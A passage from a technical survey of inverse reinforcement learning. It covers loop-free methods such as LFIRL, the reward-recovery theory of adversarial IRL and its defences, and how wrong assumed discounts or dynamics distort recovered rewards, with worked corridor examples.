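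This is a sensible standard for a shutdown system, whose users care about when it stops, but it does not test the gains. In B, a perfect score would not show whether the expert wanted the exit reward or disliked delay.

### Fitting the Q-function before the reward

IQ-Learn fits behaviour and selects a reward in the same optimisation. LFIRL, a loop-free method from September 2026, does these steps in sequence, training each part once on the fixed output of the previous one.

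LFIRL is built for continuous actions. For a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, the log-probability of an action equals its Q-value minus the value of the state, apart from a correction for a reference policy. The value of the state does not depend on the action, so the slope of the log-probability with respect to the action equals the slope of Q. A diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in many small steps, learns the slope of the log-probability from demonstrations. LFIRL trains a Q-network to match that slope, with an extra term that keeps the Q-values of the expert's actions slightly above those of nearby alternatives.

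Slopes leave the level of Q undetermined in each state. A second network therefore learns an offset b(s), which LFIRL adds to both Q and V. Its training minimises the average square of

Q(s,a) + b(s) − γ[V(s′) + b(s′)]

together with a small penalty on b itself and a term that pushes the Q-values of absorbing states to zero. LFIRL measures entropy relative to the reference policy, so a state whose Q-values are all zero also has a value of zero, and the error of log 2 described earlier does not arise.

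LFIRL penalises the square of the implied reward, as IQ-Learn does, but after the behaviour has been fitted. The level of Q is known at the absorbing states, and the penalty determines it everywhere else. With the penalty on b set to zero, this step would select almost the same rewards for the soft agent's episodes in the corridor as in the table above, with 0.05 for leaving B instead of 0.06. An analyst who knew that only the exit carried a reward would have to add that as a separate constraint.

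In the last stage, LFIRL trains a reward network on clipped single-transition values. Garg and colleagues had suggested, as future work, learning such an explicit reward from the trained Q-function.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* reports that the rewards recovered by its method, LFIRL, have an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards on individual states and actions, against 0.53 for IQ-Learn. LFIRL had the highest correlation on five of the six tasks. The exception was Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, where DIFO scored 0.83 and LFIRL 0.72. Since LFIRL and IQ-Learn select a reward in nearly the same way, the difference between their results probably comes from how accurately they fit the Q-values.

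LFIRL also trained faster. On the smallest maze, it took 0.43 hours including the diffusion policy, compared with 1.38 hours for the fastest other method and 6.88 for IQ-Learn. On a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, it took 1.71 hours, compared with 3.79 for the fastest other method.

Leaving out the offset b(s) lowered performance on every type of task. This shows that the level of Q matters when an agent trains on the recovered reward, since errors in the level can look like rewards for moving between states. The result is weaker evidence that the penalty finds the right level, because many other offsets would have produced the same behaviour.

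LFIRL still assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and that the diffusion policy has learned the slopes accurately. The slopes and the comparisons with nearby actions both come from near what the expert did, so the Q-function has little support elsewhere. Performance fell when the researchers cut the demonstrations to half and then to a quarter.

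## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and disentangled rewards

Where IQ-Learn uses a penalty to choose a reward, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) assumes that the reward depends only on the state. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL to recover a reward that could train a new policy in an environment with different dynamics from the expert's. If the assumption holds and the expert's environment has the right structure, the expert's behaviour in that single environment determines the reward up to a constant, without an anchor action or a second agent.

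### Training a policy against a classifier

AIRL alternates between training a policy to imitate the expert and training a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert rather than the policy. This setup comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates samples, such as images, and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. GAIL had already applied it to imitation, but with an unrestricted discriminator. Once GAIL's policy matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so its output contains no information about the reward.

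AIRL's discriminator also ends up at 0.5, but it has a particular form:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of the action, which the program fills in, and f is a learned score. The output is 0.5 exactly when exp f equals π(a|s). At the end of training, the policy matches the expert and the output is 0.5, so f = log π(a|s). For a softmax expert, this is the advantage.

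Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust f so that D is high on the expert's transitions and low on the policy's.
3. Train the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D).

Substituting the formula for D turns the reward in step 3 into f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so step 3 trains a soft agent whose reward is f.

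The policy moves towards the expert because it is rewarded for actions that the expert takes more often. For example, if both visit a state equally often but the expert takes some action there three times as often as the policy, the best discriminator outputs the expert's share of those transitions, 0.75. The policy then receives a reward of log 3 ≈ 1.1 for the action, so it takes the action more often, and the reward shrinks to zero as the two frequencies become equal.

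An earlier design, GAN-GCL, compared whole trajectories instead of single transitions. Fu and colleagues found that it overfitted and gave the policy a poor signal. On the Half-Cheetah running task it scored −671, while AIRL scored 1,840 with the same 50 demonstrations.

### The Bellman inversion inside the score

With an unrestricted f, AIRL would return the advantage, which explains the behaviour but already includes all the consequences of each action in the expert's environment. Fu and colleagues therefore build the score from two networks, g and h:

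f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Compare this with the advantage of an agent whose reward depends only on the state, in an environment without randomness:

A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The two expressions have the same form, with g in place of the reward and h in place of the value function. If h equals V, we can solve for g and get

g(s) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γV(s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′),

which is the inverse Bellman operator. IQ-Learn trains Q and calculates the reward from it, whereas AIRL trains the reward and the value function together and fits their combination to the advantage. In effect, h is a critic that has never seen a reward.

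The formula alone does not make h equal V. Kang shows that if g could also depend on the action, every choice of h would have a matching g that leaves the discriminator's output unchanged, just as every v gave a fitting reward in Cao and colleagues' formula. Only restricting g to states can rule out the wrong choices of h.

### Why a shaped reward can fail in a new environment

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of possible dynamics, if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They give an example of a reward that is not disentangled. An agent in state S can choose action a, which leads to state A, or action b, which leads to state B, and it returns to S from either one. It earns 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, so it should always choose a. Shaping with a potential of 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, with γ = 1, moves the rewards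 one step earlier. The agent now earns 1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and 0 for returning to S.

Both rewards lead to the same behaviour until someone swaps the destinations, so that a leads to B. A new agent trained on the true reward then chooses b, while one trained on the shaped reward still chooses a and visits B on every round.

This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which holds for any dynamics as long as the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is calculated from the state the agent actually reaches. After the swap, that term would be −1 for choosing a, but a reward stored as a function of s and a still contains the potential of the old destination.

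Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about disentangled rewards, both for a true reward that depends only on the state. In one, they prove that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. To see why for rewards of the form r(s,a), consider an environment in which every action has the same effect. All actions are equally good there under the true reward, so the learned reward must be equal for all of them.

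The theorem as worded also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is too strong for them. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on s′, yet by the shaping theorem it has the same optimal policy as r(s) under any dynamics. So if AIRL has found the right g, its whole score f should transfer as well as g does, provided that f is evaluated at the next states reached under the new dynamics and h is zero at terminal states.

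### When behaviour determines a state-only reward

The other theorem says when AIRL can succeed. Let the true reward be r(s), and let r′(s) be another state-only reward that gives a softmax agent the same policy in the expert's environment. The two can differ only by shaping, so for every state s and every action a,

r′(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so E[Φ(s′)] must be the same for every action in s. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one state, so all states the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential.

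Two states are linked if some state leads to both of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Linked states have the same potential. If all states are linked, which Fu and colleagues call the decomposability condition, then Φ is some constant k everywhere and r′(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)k. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from the reward does not affect behaviour under any dynamics, so r′ is disentangled. In a task that can end, holding the terminal state's potential at zero makes k zero too.

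Another way to see the result is to ask what a choice reveals. When the reward depends only on the state, it is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ × (value of the state that a leads to − value of the state that b leads to)

Each choice compares the values of two states, and a chain of links lets an observer compare any state with any other.

An environment with only two states, X and Y, shows what happens without links. Every action in X leads to Y, and every action in Y leads to X. The true rewards are 0.5 in X and 0 in Y, and γ = 0.9. Shaping with Φ(X) = 1 and Φ(Y) = 0 gives

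r′(X) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −0.5

r′(Y) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.

These are also state-only rewards, so AIRL could return them. They do no harm as long as the agent has to alternate between the two states. If it can stay in place, an agent with the true reward stays in X, while an agent with the shaped reward stays in Y, where it earns nothing. The expert never chooses between X and Y because no state leads to both, so its behaviour is consistent with any rewards for the two states.

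If the expert itself had been able to stay in its current state, AIRL could have recovered the difference. A soft expert would then choose X as its next state about 61% of the time, from either state. The log-odds are 0.45, and dividing by γ gives a difference in value of 0.5. Both states offer the same choice of next states, so this is also the difference in reward. Fu and colleagues note that adding the option to stay in every state makes an environment decomposable if the agent can reach every state from every other.

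### Four conditions for recovering the reward

Kang states the requirements more strictly than Fu and colleagues do. The reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, the transitions must link and cover all the states, and training must reach the exact optimum. AIRL then gives g = r + (1 − γ)c and h = V + c for some constant c.

The corridor violates the condition on the reward because the agent earns 1 for an action (leaving B), not for being in a state. A state-only reward of −0.11 in both A and B still reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, because shaping can turn an exit reward of 1 into a penalty of 0.11 for every step in the corridor. AIRL would return that penalty with no sign of a problem. In the rebuilt corridor, where staying in A leads to B, a new agent would then leave at once for −0.11 instead of going through B for −0.21, and miss the real reward.

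With more actions per state, a state-only reward often can't reproduce behaviour that depends on rewards for actions, so the imitation gets worse. This may explain Fu and colleagues' results on Half-Cheetah, where AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward but 892 with a state-only one. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the restriction made almost no difference (139 unrestricted, 136 state-only).

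When transitions are random, AIRL's score changes with the next state, but the advantage is a single number for each state and action. The score therefore can't equal the advantage for every outcome unless h is the same for all possible next states. At best, the score's average over next states equals the advantage. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with a learned model's estimate of its average, which removes this mismatch except for the model's error.

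The variant does not solve the other problem, which is that equal average potentials no longer imply equal potentials. For example, an environment could have three states, L, M and H, with the same two actions in each. One action leads to M, and the other leads to L or H with equal probability, so all three states are linked. If the potentials are 0 in L, 1 in M and 2 in H, their average is 1 after either action, so shaping with them does not affect the agent's choices and still gives a state-only reward. With γ = 0.9, shaping raises the reward in L by 0.9 and lowers the reward in H by 1.1. A new agent that could choose between L and H would use rewards whose difference was wrong by 2.

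Fu and colleagues state their first theorem without requiring deterministic dynamics, but this example satisfies decomposability and contradicts the theorem. In their proof, they infer equal potentials from equal averages, which is valid only when each action has a single outcome. For random outcomes, Kang requires a completeness condition, under which only a constant potential has the same average after every action.

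The condition on transitions also fails if the agent can be in some state s only at the start. No transition leads into s, so h(s) appears only in the difference g(s) − h(s). Raising both g(s) and h(s) by 10 leaves every score unchanged, so the reward for s could be anything. If the environment splits into groups of states with no links between them, each group can have its own constant, as X and Y do.

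f equals the expert's advantage only if the policy has matched the expert and the networks can represent the best discriminator. Otherwise, f describes the difference between the expert and an imperfect imitator. Adversarial training often fails to converge. AIRL also has to run its policy in the environment throughout training, so it can't learn from a fixed dataset alone.

Kang adds Cao and colleagues' objection that models which weight trajectories by the exponential of their summed rewards are myopic. Fu and colleagues derive AIRL from such a model, whose predictions differ from a soft agent's behaviour when outcomes are random. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action with reward 2 and a gamble equally likely to give 4 or 0, with no discounting. A soft agent chooses each half the time. The trajectory model chooses the gamble 79% of the time, because it averages the exponentials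 of the rewards, and exp(4) dominates that average.

The objection is probably a bigger problem for the derivation than for the policies AIRL trains. In step 3 the policy collects its rewards in the real environment, where it can't control how random transitions turn out. But the trajectory model is not a valid starting point for showing that f is the right advantage when transitions are random.

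### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small problems with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transitions. The reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 in all others. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent trained on it performed optimally under a new set of transitions. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and a new agent trained on it did only slightly better than a random policy.

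These problems favour AIRL because four actions in each of 16 states give 48 independent comparisons between actions to rule out only 15 differences in potential. With randomly drawn transitions, a non-constant potential almost certainly fails at least one of the comparisons.

In the next test, a point moved through a small maze to a goal, passing a wall on the left in training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced agents that reached the goal consistently in the altered maze. GAN-GCL scored −40.2 with a reward that depended on states and actions and −41.8 with a state-only reward, and a policy copied from GAIL scored −29.9 (higher is better). The copied policy and the rewards that depended on actions sent the agent along the old route, which the wall now blocked.

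In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues changed the agent's body. After AIRL had learned from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, they shrank and disabled its two front legs. The old gait no longer worked, so a new policy had to use a different one.

| What the disabled ant used | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −43.4 |
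| GAN-GCL reward, states and actions | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. With the other methods, it did not move forwards at all. This is good evidence that the reward captured the goal rather than the old gait. It is weaker evidence that AIRL recovered the true reward exactly, because training with a reward that matched the true one up to a constant should have scored about 315 under the same algorithm.

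The network design may also have helped. In the continuous control tasks, g was linear and h was a two-layer network, so g could not easily represent a complicated shaping term. The theorems do not account for this, but a simple g makes a wrong split between reward and potential less likely if the true reward is also simple.

### Rewards that depend on the last policy

A discriminator learns to separate the expert from the current policy, and it can lose what it learned from earlier, worse policies. A new agent needs that information because it starts out badly. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, though they expected this to help only partly.

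Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) argue in *f-IRL* that rewards from adversarial imitation are unsuitable for training a new policy from scratch. Their method does not need h. It trains a soft agent on the current reward r(s), compares how often the agent and the expert visit each state, raises the reward on trajectories through states that the expert visits more, and then trains the agent again. Each reward update takes more computation, but the method produces a single fixed reward whose soft policy visits the same states as the expert. It can also work from a description of which states the expert should visit, without recorded actions.

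Ni and colleagues claim to recover a state-only reward up to a constant. They base this claim on Fu and colleagues' first theorem, so the same conditions apply. In the cycle between X and Y, the agent visits both states equally often whatever the reward, so the method would have nothing to correct.

They also report that AIRL performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning" when it used soft actor-critic (SAC), a training algorithm that rewards entropy and reuses stored transitions.

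*oIRL* (2020), by David Venuto, Doina Precup and colleagues, keeps AIRL's discriminator but gives the agent options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps, such as crossing a room. Each option has its own discriminator and reward, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. The aim is to transfer tasks that a single reward function describes badly, but the rewards still come from an AIRL-style split, so which states are compared matters within each option too.

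### Defences of AIRL

Two papers from 2024 attribute AIRL's poor transfer results to the algorithm that trains its policy: *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) and, later that year, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou). Both also replace decomposability with a condition they describe as easier to satisfy.

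The new condition requires P − I to have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states and P is the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another, averaged over its actions. The cycle between X and Y meets this condition, since P − I has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and therefore rank 1. But behaviour in the cycle is consistent with any rewards, so the condition is not sufficient.

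The proof's mistake is to average the shaping equation over the expert's actions, which removes the comparison between actions that could have ruled out wrong rewards. Let b be the difference between the recovered and true rewards. Averaging gives (γP − I)Φ = b, with one equation for each state. The proof then sets b = 0, which amounts to assuming that the recovered reward is already correct. But γP − I is invertible for any γ below 1, so every b has a matching potential Φ.

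The same averaging undermines a counterexample in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. From the middle one of three states, the expert moves to each state with probability one third, and it can never leave either outer state. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, and the paper concludes that AIRL must fail. Whether it does depends on the actions. AIRL can succeed if three different actions lead to the three states, because the expert's choices then show how all three values compare, but it fails if every action moves the expert at random.

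Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also show that large, randomly drawn transition matrices almost always satisfy the rank condition. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, P − I had one singular value of zero and the others were close to 1. This does not help AIRL if the condition is the wrong one. Their basic model also lets an agent jump from any state to any other in one step, which a maze does not allow. They extend the proof to cover obstacles, but only a limited number. A similar analysis of the differences between actions would be more relevant, and the 16-state experiment suggests that it might favour AIRL.

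The advice about training algorithms has better support. Both papers recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses fresh data from the current policy, then training the new agent with SAC. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this on three pairs of mazes and on ants with disabled or lengthened legs. In all five tests, agents trained this way performed nearly as well as an SAC agent trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new agent. This could explain some of the disappointing results from other researchers, several of whom learned the reward with SAC.

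The papers give different reasons for preferring PPO to SAC. The earlier one derives an extra entropy term in the rewards that SAC recovers, but it assumes that the expert is optimal without an entropy bonus while the learner receives one. The extra term comes from this use of the wrong bootstrap rule and would not arise with a soft expert. The later paper attributes the problem to the variance of importance weights, which correct for data from older policies, but SAC as usually implemented does not use these weights. So PPO may well be the better choice for reasons that neither derivation includes.

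In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that conditions such as the rank test of Rolland and colleagues guarantee transfer when the observer knows the experts' policies exactly, but not when the observer has only demonstrations. They prove that a reward can transfer to any dynamics if it is learned from at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. For a single expert, as in AIRL, their guarantee covers only local changes in the dynamics.

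## How the assumed dynamics and discount change the recovered reward

The inverse Bellman operator needs the dynamics P and the discount factor γ, but an analyst may have only estimates of them, written P̂ and γ̂ here. A wrong estimate of either changes the recovered reward, even when the Q-function is exact.

### The error formula

With the estimates, the operator returns Q(s,a) − γ̂E_P̂[V(s′)], where the subscript shows which dynamics the average uses. The true reward is Q(s,a) − γE_P[V(s′)]. Both contain the same V, because the bootstrap rule computes it from the Q-values without using P or γ. Subtract the true reward from the recovered one, then add and subtract γ̂E_P[V(s′)], and the error splits into a discount term and a dynamics term:

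r̂ − r = (γ − γ̂)E_P[V(s′)] + γ̂(E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)])

If the assumed discount is too low, the inversion subtracts too little of the next state's value, and the remainder stays in the recovered reward. The same happens if the dynamics model predicts a less valuable next state than the real one.

### A wrong discount

If the analyst knows the corridor's dynamics but not its discount, the error in each action's recovered reward is (0.9 − γ̂) times the value of the state the action leads to.

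| Action | True reward | r̂ with γ̂ = 0.8 | r̂ with γ̂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| go in A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| stay in A | 0 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| go in B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.09 |

The recovered reward for going in B is correct at any assumed discount because that action leads to T, which has a value of zero. For every other action, the recovered reward is positive at an assumed discount of 0.8 and negative at 0.99.

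The wrong discount goes unnoticed if the agent plans with the same discount used to recover the rewards. The original Q-values solve the Bellman equation for the γ̂ = 0.8 rewards at a discount of 0.8, so an agent that plans at 0.8 recovers those Q-values and leaves through the exit. At γ = 0.95, staying in B forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, while leaving is worth 1, so the agent never leaves. Even at the true discount of 0.9, staying forever and leaving are tied at 1.

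Assuming too high a discount penalises each unrewarded step, much as the wrong bootstrap rule did, so distant goals look not worth reaching. If the corridor had more unrewarded states before B, an agent k steps from B, using the rewards recovered with γ̂ = 0.99 and the true discount, would expect a return of 0.9ᵏ(1 − k/10) for walking to the exit, which is negative when k > 10.

These errors grow with the values, which are largest when γ is close to 1. An agent that earns 1 at every step with γ = 0.99 has a value of 100. Inverting its Q-function with γ̂ = 0.98 gives a reward of 100 − 0.98 × 100 = 2, so an error of 0.01 in the discount doubles the recovered reward.

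### A wrong model of the dynamics

Now suppose the discount is right but the model wrongly predicts that staying in A leads to B. The inversion then subtracts the discounted value of B instead of A, so the recovered reward for staying in A is 0.81 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.09. This error does no harm in the corridor because the agent should not stay in A anyway.

A model in which staying in B leads to T is worse. The inversion then subtracts nothing, so the recovered reward for staying in B is 0.9. An agent that plans with this reward in the real corridor stays in B forever, for a discounted total of 9.

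We can bound the dynamics term without knowing which states the model confuses. The total variation distance between P and P̂ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of next states. It is also the share of probability that we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving that share can change the average of V by at most the share times the difference between the highest and lowest values, so

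|dynamics term| ≤ γ̂ × (total variation distance) × (max V − min V).

In both corridor examples, the model assigns all the probability to the wrong state, so the distance is 1 and the bound is 0.9. The error for staying in B equals the bound. The error for staying in A is only a tenth of the bound because A and B have similar values.

For long-horizon tasks, the bound allows very large errors. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, an estimate of their probability from 100 observed transitions will typically be off by about 0.05. This can change the recovered reward by up to 0.99 × 0.05 × 100 ≈ 5, five times the largest possible reward. Actual errors are usually far smaller because most actions lead to states with similar values, except for actions that risk leading to a much worse state or have a chance of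 leading to a much better one.

The inversion uses the dynamics only to average V, so an error that moves probability between equally valuable states costs nothing.

### Assuming a discount when only behaviour is available

With behaviour alone, the analyst also uses γ̂ to work out V, so the error formula for an exact Q-function no longer applies. The Boltzmann-rational agent from the earlier sections prefers going to staying by 0.1 in B and 0.09 in A. If staying is an anchor action with a reward of zero, then

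V(B) = 0.1/(1 − γ̂) and V(A) = 0.09/(1 − γ̂).

The reward for leaving B is V(B), and the reward for choosing "go" in A is V(A) − γ̂V(B). The table also shows how often each set of rewards predicts that the agent will choose "stay" in A in the rebuilt corridor, where "stay" leads to B and "go" leads straight out.

| Assumed discount | Reward for go in A | Reward for go in B | Predicted choice of stay in the rebuilt A |
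|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.9 (true) | 0 | 1 | 71% |
| 0.99 | −0.9 | 10 | over 99.9% |

All four rows fit the behaviour in the original corridor exactly. At a discount of 0, only the present step counts, and the reward favours going. At 0.99, the agent accepts a penalty in A to get a large reward in B.

Magnac and Thesmar proved that, for dynamic discrete choice models in general, once the analyst has fixed an anchor, exactly one reward function fits the choices at each discount from 0 up to (but not including) 1. Kang shows that entropy-seeking agents and dynamic discrete choice agents are the same model, so the result also holds for IRL with softmax agents.

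Researchers therefore tend to assume a discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known because identifying it takes further assumptions or data. Economists often pick a plausible value, such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord (2020) set out to replace this practice with evidence in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*. Estimates of people's discount factors differ widely between populations and kinds of choice, so a value that suits one application may be wrong for another.

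### When choices reveal the discount

An analyst can learn the discount from a change that affects future rewards but not the present one. A patient agent will respond to such a change, unlike an agent with a discount of zero. Abbring and Daljord cite a study of textbook buyers that used this idea, assuming that a book's expected resale price matters to a student only later. A study of mobile-phone plans instead used a final period, when the customer has no future to consider. An analyst can infer the rewards from choices in that period, and then the discount from choices in the period before it.

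Abbring and Daljord formalise the idea as an exclusion restriction, an assumption that two choices have the same immediate reward. The choices can be different actions, or the same action in different states. In the corridor, suppose the analyst assumes that going and staying in A earn the same reward, which the anchor sets to zero. The formula for going in A then gives V(A) = γV(B), so the discount is the ratio of the agent's two preferences, 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. The same assumption gives 0.9 for the soft agent if the analyst uses the soft value.

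In other tasks, more than one discount may fit the same preference. Suppose two choices earn the same reward now, but one also brings a reward of 1 after one step and a penalty of 1 after two. An agent with discount γ should prefer that choice by γ − γ². A preference of 0.16 fits both a discount of 0.2, at which the agent gives little weight to either consequence, and a discount of 0.8, at which the later penalty cancels most of the benefit.

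In Abbring and Daljord's general equation, the future benefits and costs are not known rewards. The analyst computes them from how often the agent takes the anchor in each state, so the discount is the only unknown. The equation compares the logarithm of the odds of taking an action instead of the anchor across the two choices:

difference in log-odds = γ × difference in how much each action raises E[V(s′)] above the anchor's

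V depends on γ through the anchor's Bellman equation, so the right-hand side can rise and fall as γ changes. Abbring and Daljord prove that the equation has finitely many solutions if we exclude discounts close to 1. It has only one solution in stopping problems and in renewal problems, where one action, such as replacing a bus engine, resets the state.

Magnac and Thesmar had earlier given a condition that leaves a single discount. They compare two plans that differ only in the first step, where one takes some action and the other takes the anchor. Both plans then take the anchor in the second step and the best actions after that. If the difference in value between the plans is the same in two states, the equation for γ is linear and has one solution unless its slope is zero.

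Abbring and Daljord object that this difference includes future values as well as present rewards, and that few natural experiments would hold it constant. They also found that applied researchers often cite the result for assumptions it does not cover. For example, a 2016 study of housing choices argued that a neighbourhood's past amenities help predict its future ones without affecting residents' present utility. This assumption concerns immediate rewards, so it narrows the discount to a finite set of values but may not determine which one is correct.

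Unlike an anchor, an exclusion restriction can turn out to be wrong. If the agent's preference for going were 0.12 in A and 0.1 in B, the corridor equation would give an impossible discount of 1.2. Either the restriction or the model of the agent would then be wrong. An analyst with several restrictions can also check whether the resulting equations share a solution.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows how random the agent's choices are. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that, if the distribution of the agent's hidden shocks can take nearly any form, choices are consistent with every discount between 0 and 1. People may also have no single discount factor. Experiments often find that people give extra weight to the present, whereas the Bellman equation multiplies by the same γ at every step. Fitting one γ to such a person's choices would put part of that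 present bias into the recovered reward.

### The dynamics that the agent believes in

For a critic trained on a real reward signal, the right P is the one that produced its training data. If a robot's critic was trained in a simulator whose floor has more grip than the real floor, inverting it with transitions from the real floor would make the difference in grip appear as part of the reward, even though those transitions are more accurate.

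When the demonstrator is a person, the right P is the dynamics that person believes in. Someone who hits a tennis ball into the net wanted it to go over. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models such mistakes as good decisions under mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. It cites research in which people ignored or underestimated inertia when predicting how objects move.

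Suppose an agent in the corridor has the two actions in A the wrong way round. It believes that staying leads to B and that going leaves it in A. Its Q-values in A are then 0.9 for staying and 0.81 for going, so it usually stays, and it gets nowhere. Inverting with the real dynamics gives

staying in A: 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09

going in A: 0.81 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.09.

The agent seems to like A. An assistant that planned with these rewards would keep the agent in A, because staying there forever is worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 and going to the exit is worth 0.81. Inverting with the dynamics the agent believes correctly gives zero reward for both actions, and an assistant that planned with that reward and the real dynamics would take the agent to the exit.

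Shaping cannot correct the wrong reward. Bringing both rewards in A back to zero requires a potential of 0.9 in A and 1.1 in B, which changes the reward for leaving B from 1 to −0.1. When the assumed dynamics are wrong, the true reward may not be in the shaping family that fits the behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues estimate a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, came three years before the similarly named IQ-Learn and solves a different problem. It fits a Q-function for each task and one dynamics model shared by all the tasks. It maximises the probability of the person's actions and penalises any Q-function that violates the soft Bellman equation under the shared model.

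One task is rarely enough to identify what an agent believes about the dynamics. In the corridor, the agent's slight preference for going over staying in A fits two beliefs: that staying leaves it in A, or that staying leads to B with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the task. Under either belief, staying is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A second task that paid 1 for staying in A would distinguish the two. An agent with the first belief, which is correct, could collect the reward forever, for a discounted total of 10, while an agent with the second would expect to collect it only once.

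When the real dynamics are available, Reddy and colleagues can also restrict the beliefs by assuming that the person expects only outcomes that can follow from the present state but may be confused about which action produces them. This assumption covers the agent that had its actions the wrong way round, but not a person who believes in an impossible shortcut.

In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues ran maximum-entropy IRL on demonstrations from users with wrong beliefs about the dynamics. It learned the users' rewards accurately when it used their estimated beliefs, but failed when it used the real dynamics. When 12 people played the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, their estimated beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the real physics did. A program then used these beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go and chose the action that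 would take the craft there under the real physics.

The grid-world experiment is good evidence that wrong dynamics can ruin a recovered reward, since the researchers knew the true reward. The human study supports the narrower claim that physics different from the game's fit players' actions better. A model with adjustable dynamics has more freedom to fit actions, including those that result from habits or slow reactions rather than beliefs. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which is more plausible for an experienced operator than for someone still learning the controls.

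### Recovering dynamics from values

If the reward is known, the Bellman equation can supply the dynamics instead. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, considers deterministic tasks. Rearranging the equation gives the value of the next state:

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r(s,a))/γ

The next state is then whichever state has this value. In the corridor, staying in A gives 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, the value of A. Going from A gives 1, the value of B, and going from B gives 0, the value of T.

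A wrong discount now produces wrong dynamics. With γ̂ = 0.8, the calculated next-state value for staying in A is about 1.01. This is closest to the value of B, so staying in A appears to move the agent forwards.

The method also needs every state to have a different value. Adamczyk proves that when the values differ by more than δ, the calculation identifies every next state if the critic's errors are below δ/(2/γ + 2). In the corridor, where the values of A and B differ by 0.1, the critic can be off by about 0.02. In a small test with exact values, the method identified every next state correctly.

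Larger tasks seldom meet the condition that every state has a different value. In a maze with a single goal, all states at the same distance from the goal have the same value. If a state has two or more continuous coordinates, such as position and speed, no continuous value function can meet the condition. Adamczyk suggests using value functions from several tasks, since each one rules out some candidates for the next state.

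Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, develop this idea and extend it to random transitions. They study agents that learn a Q-function for each of several goals, where each goal g has its own known reward for reaching a state. For a given state and action, the Bellman equation is

Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′|s,a) M(s′,g), with M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g).

The analyst knows Q and M, so the only unknowns are the probabilities, and each goal supplies one linear equation for them.

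Their algorithm, P-learning, starts with a guess at the dynamics and adjusts it until the Bellman equation holds. Q-learning changes the Q-values to fit the environment, while P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and changes the model. If P and Q are lists of numbers for one state and action, and M is a matrix with a row for each goal, each update is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q),

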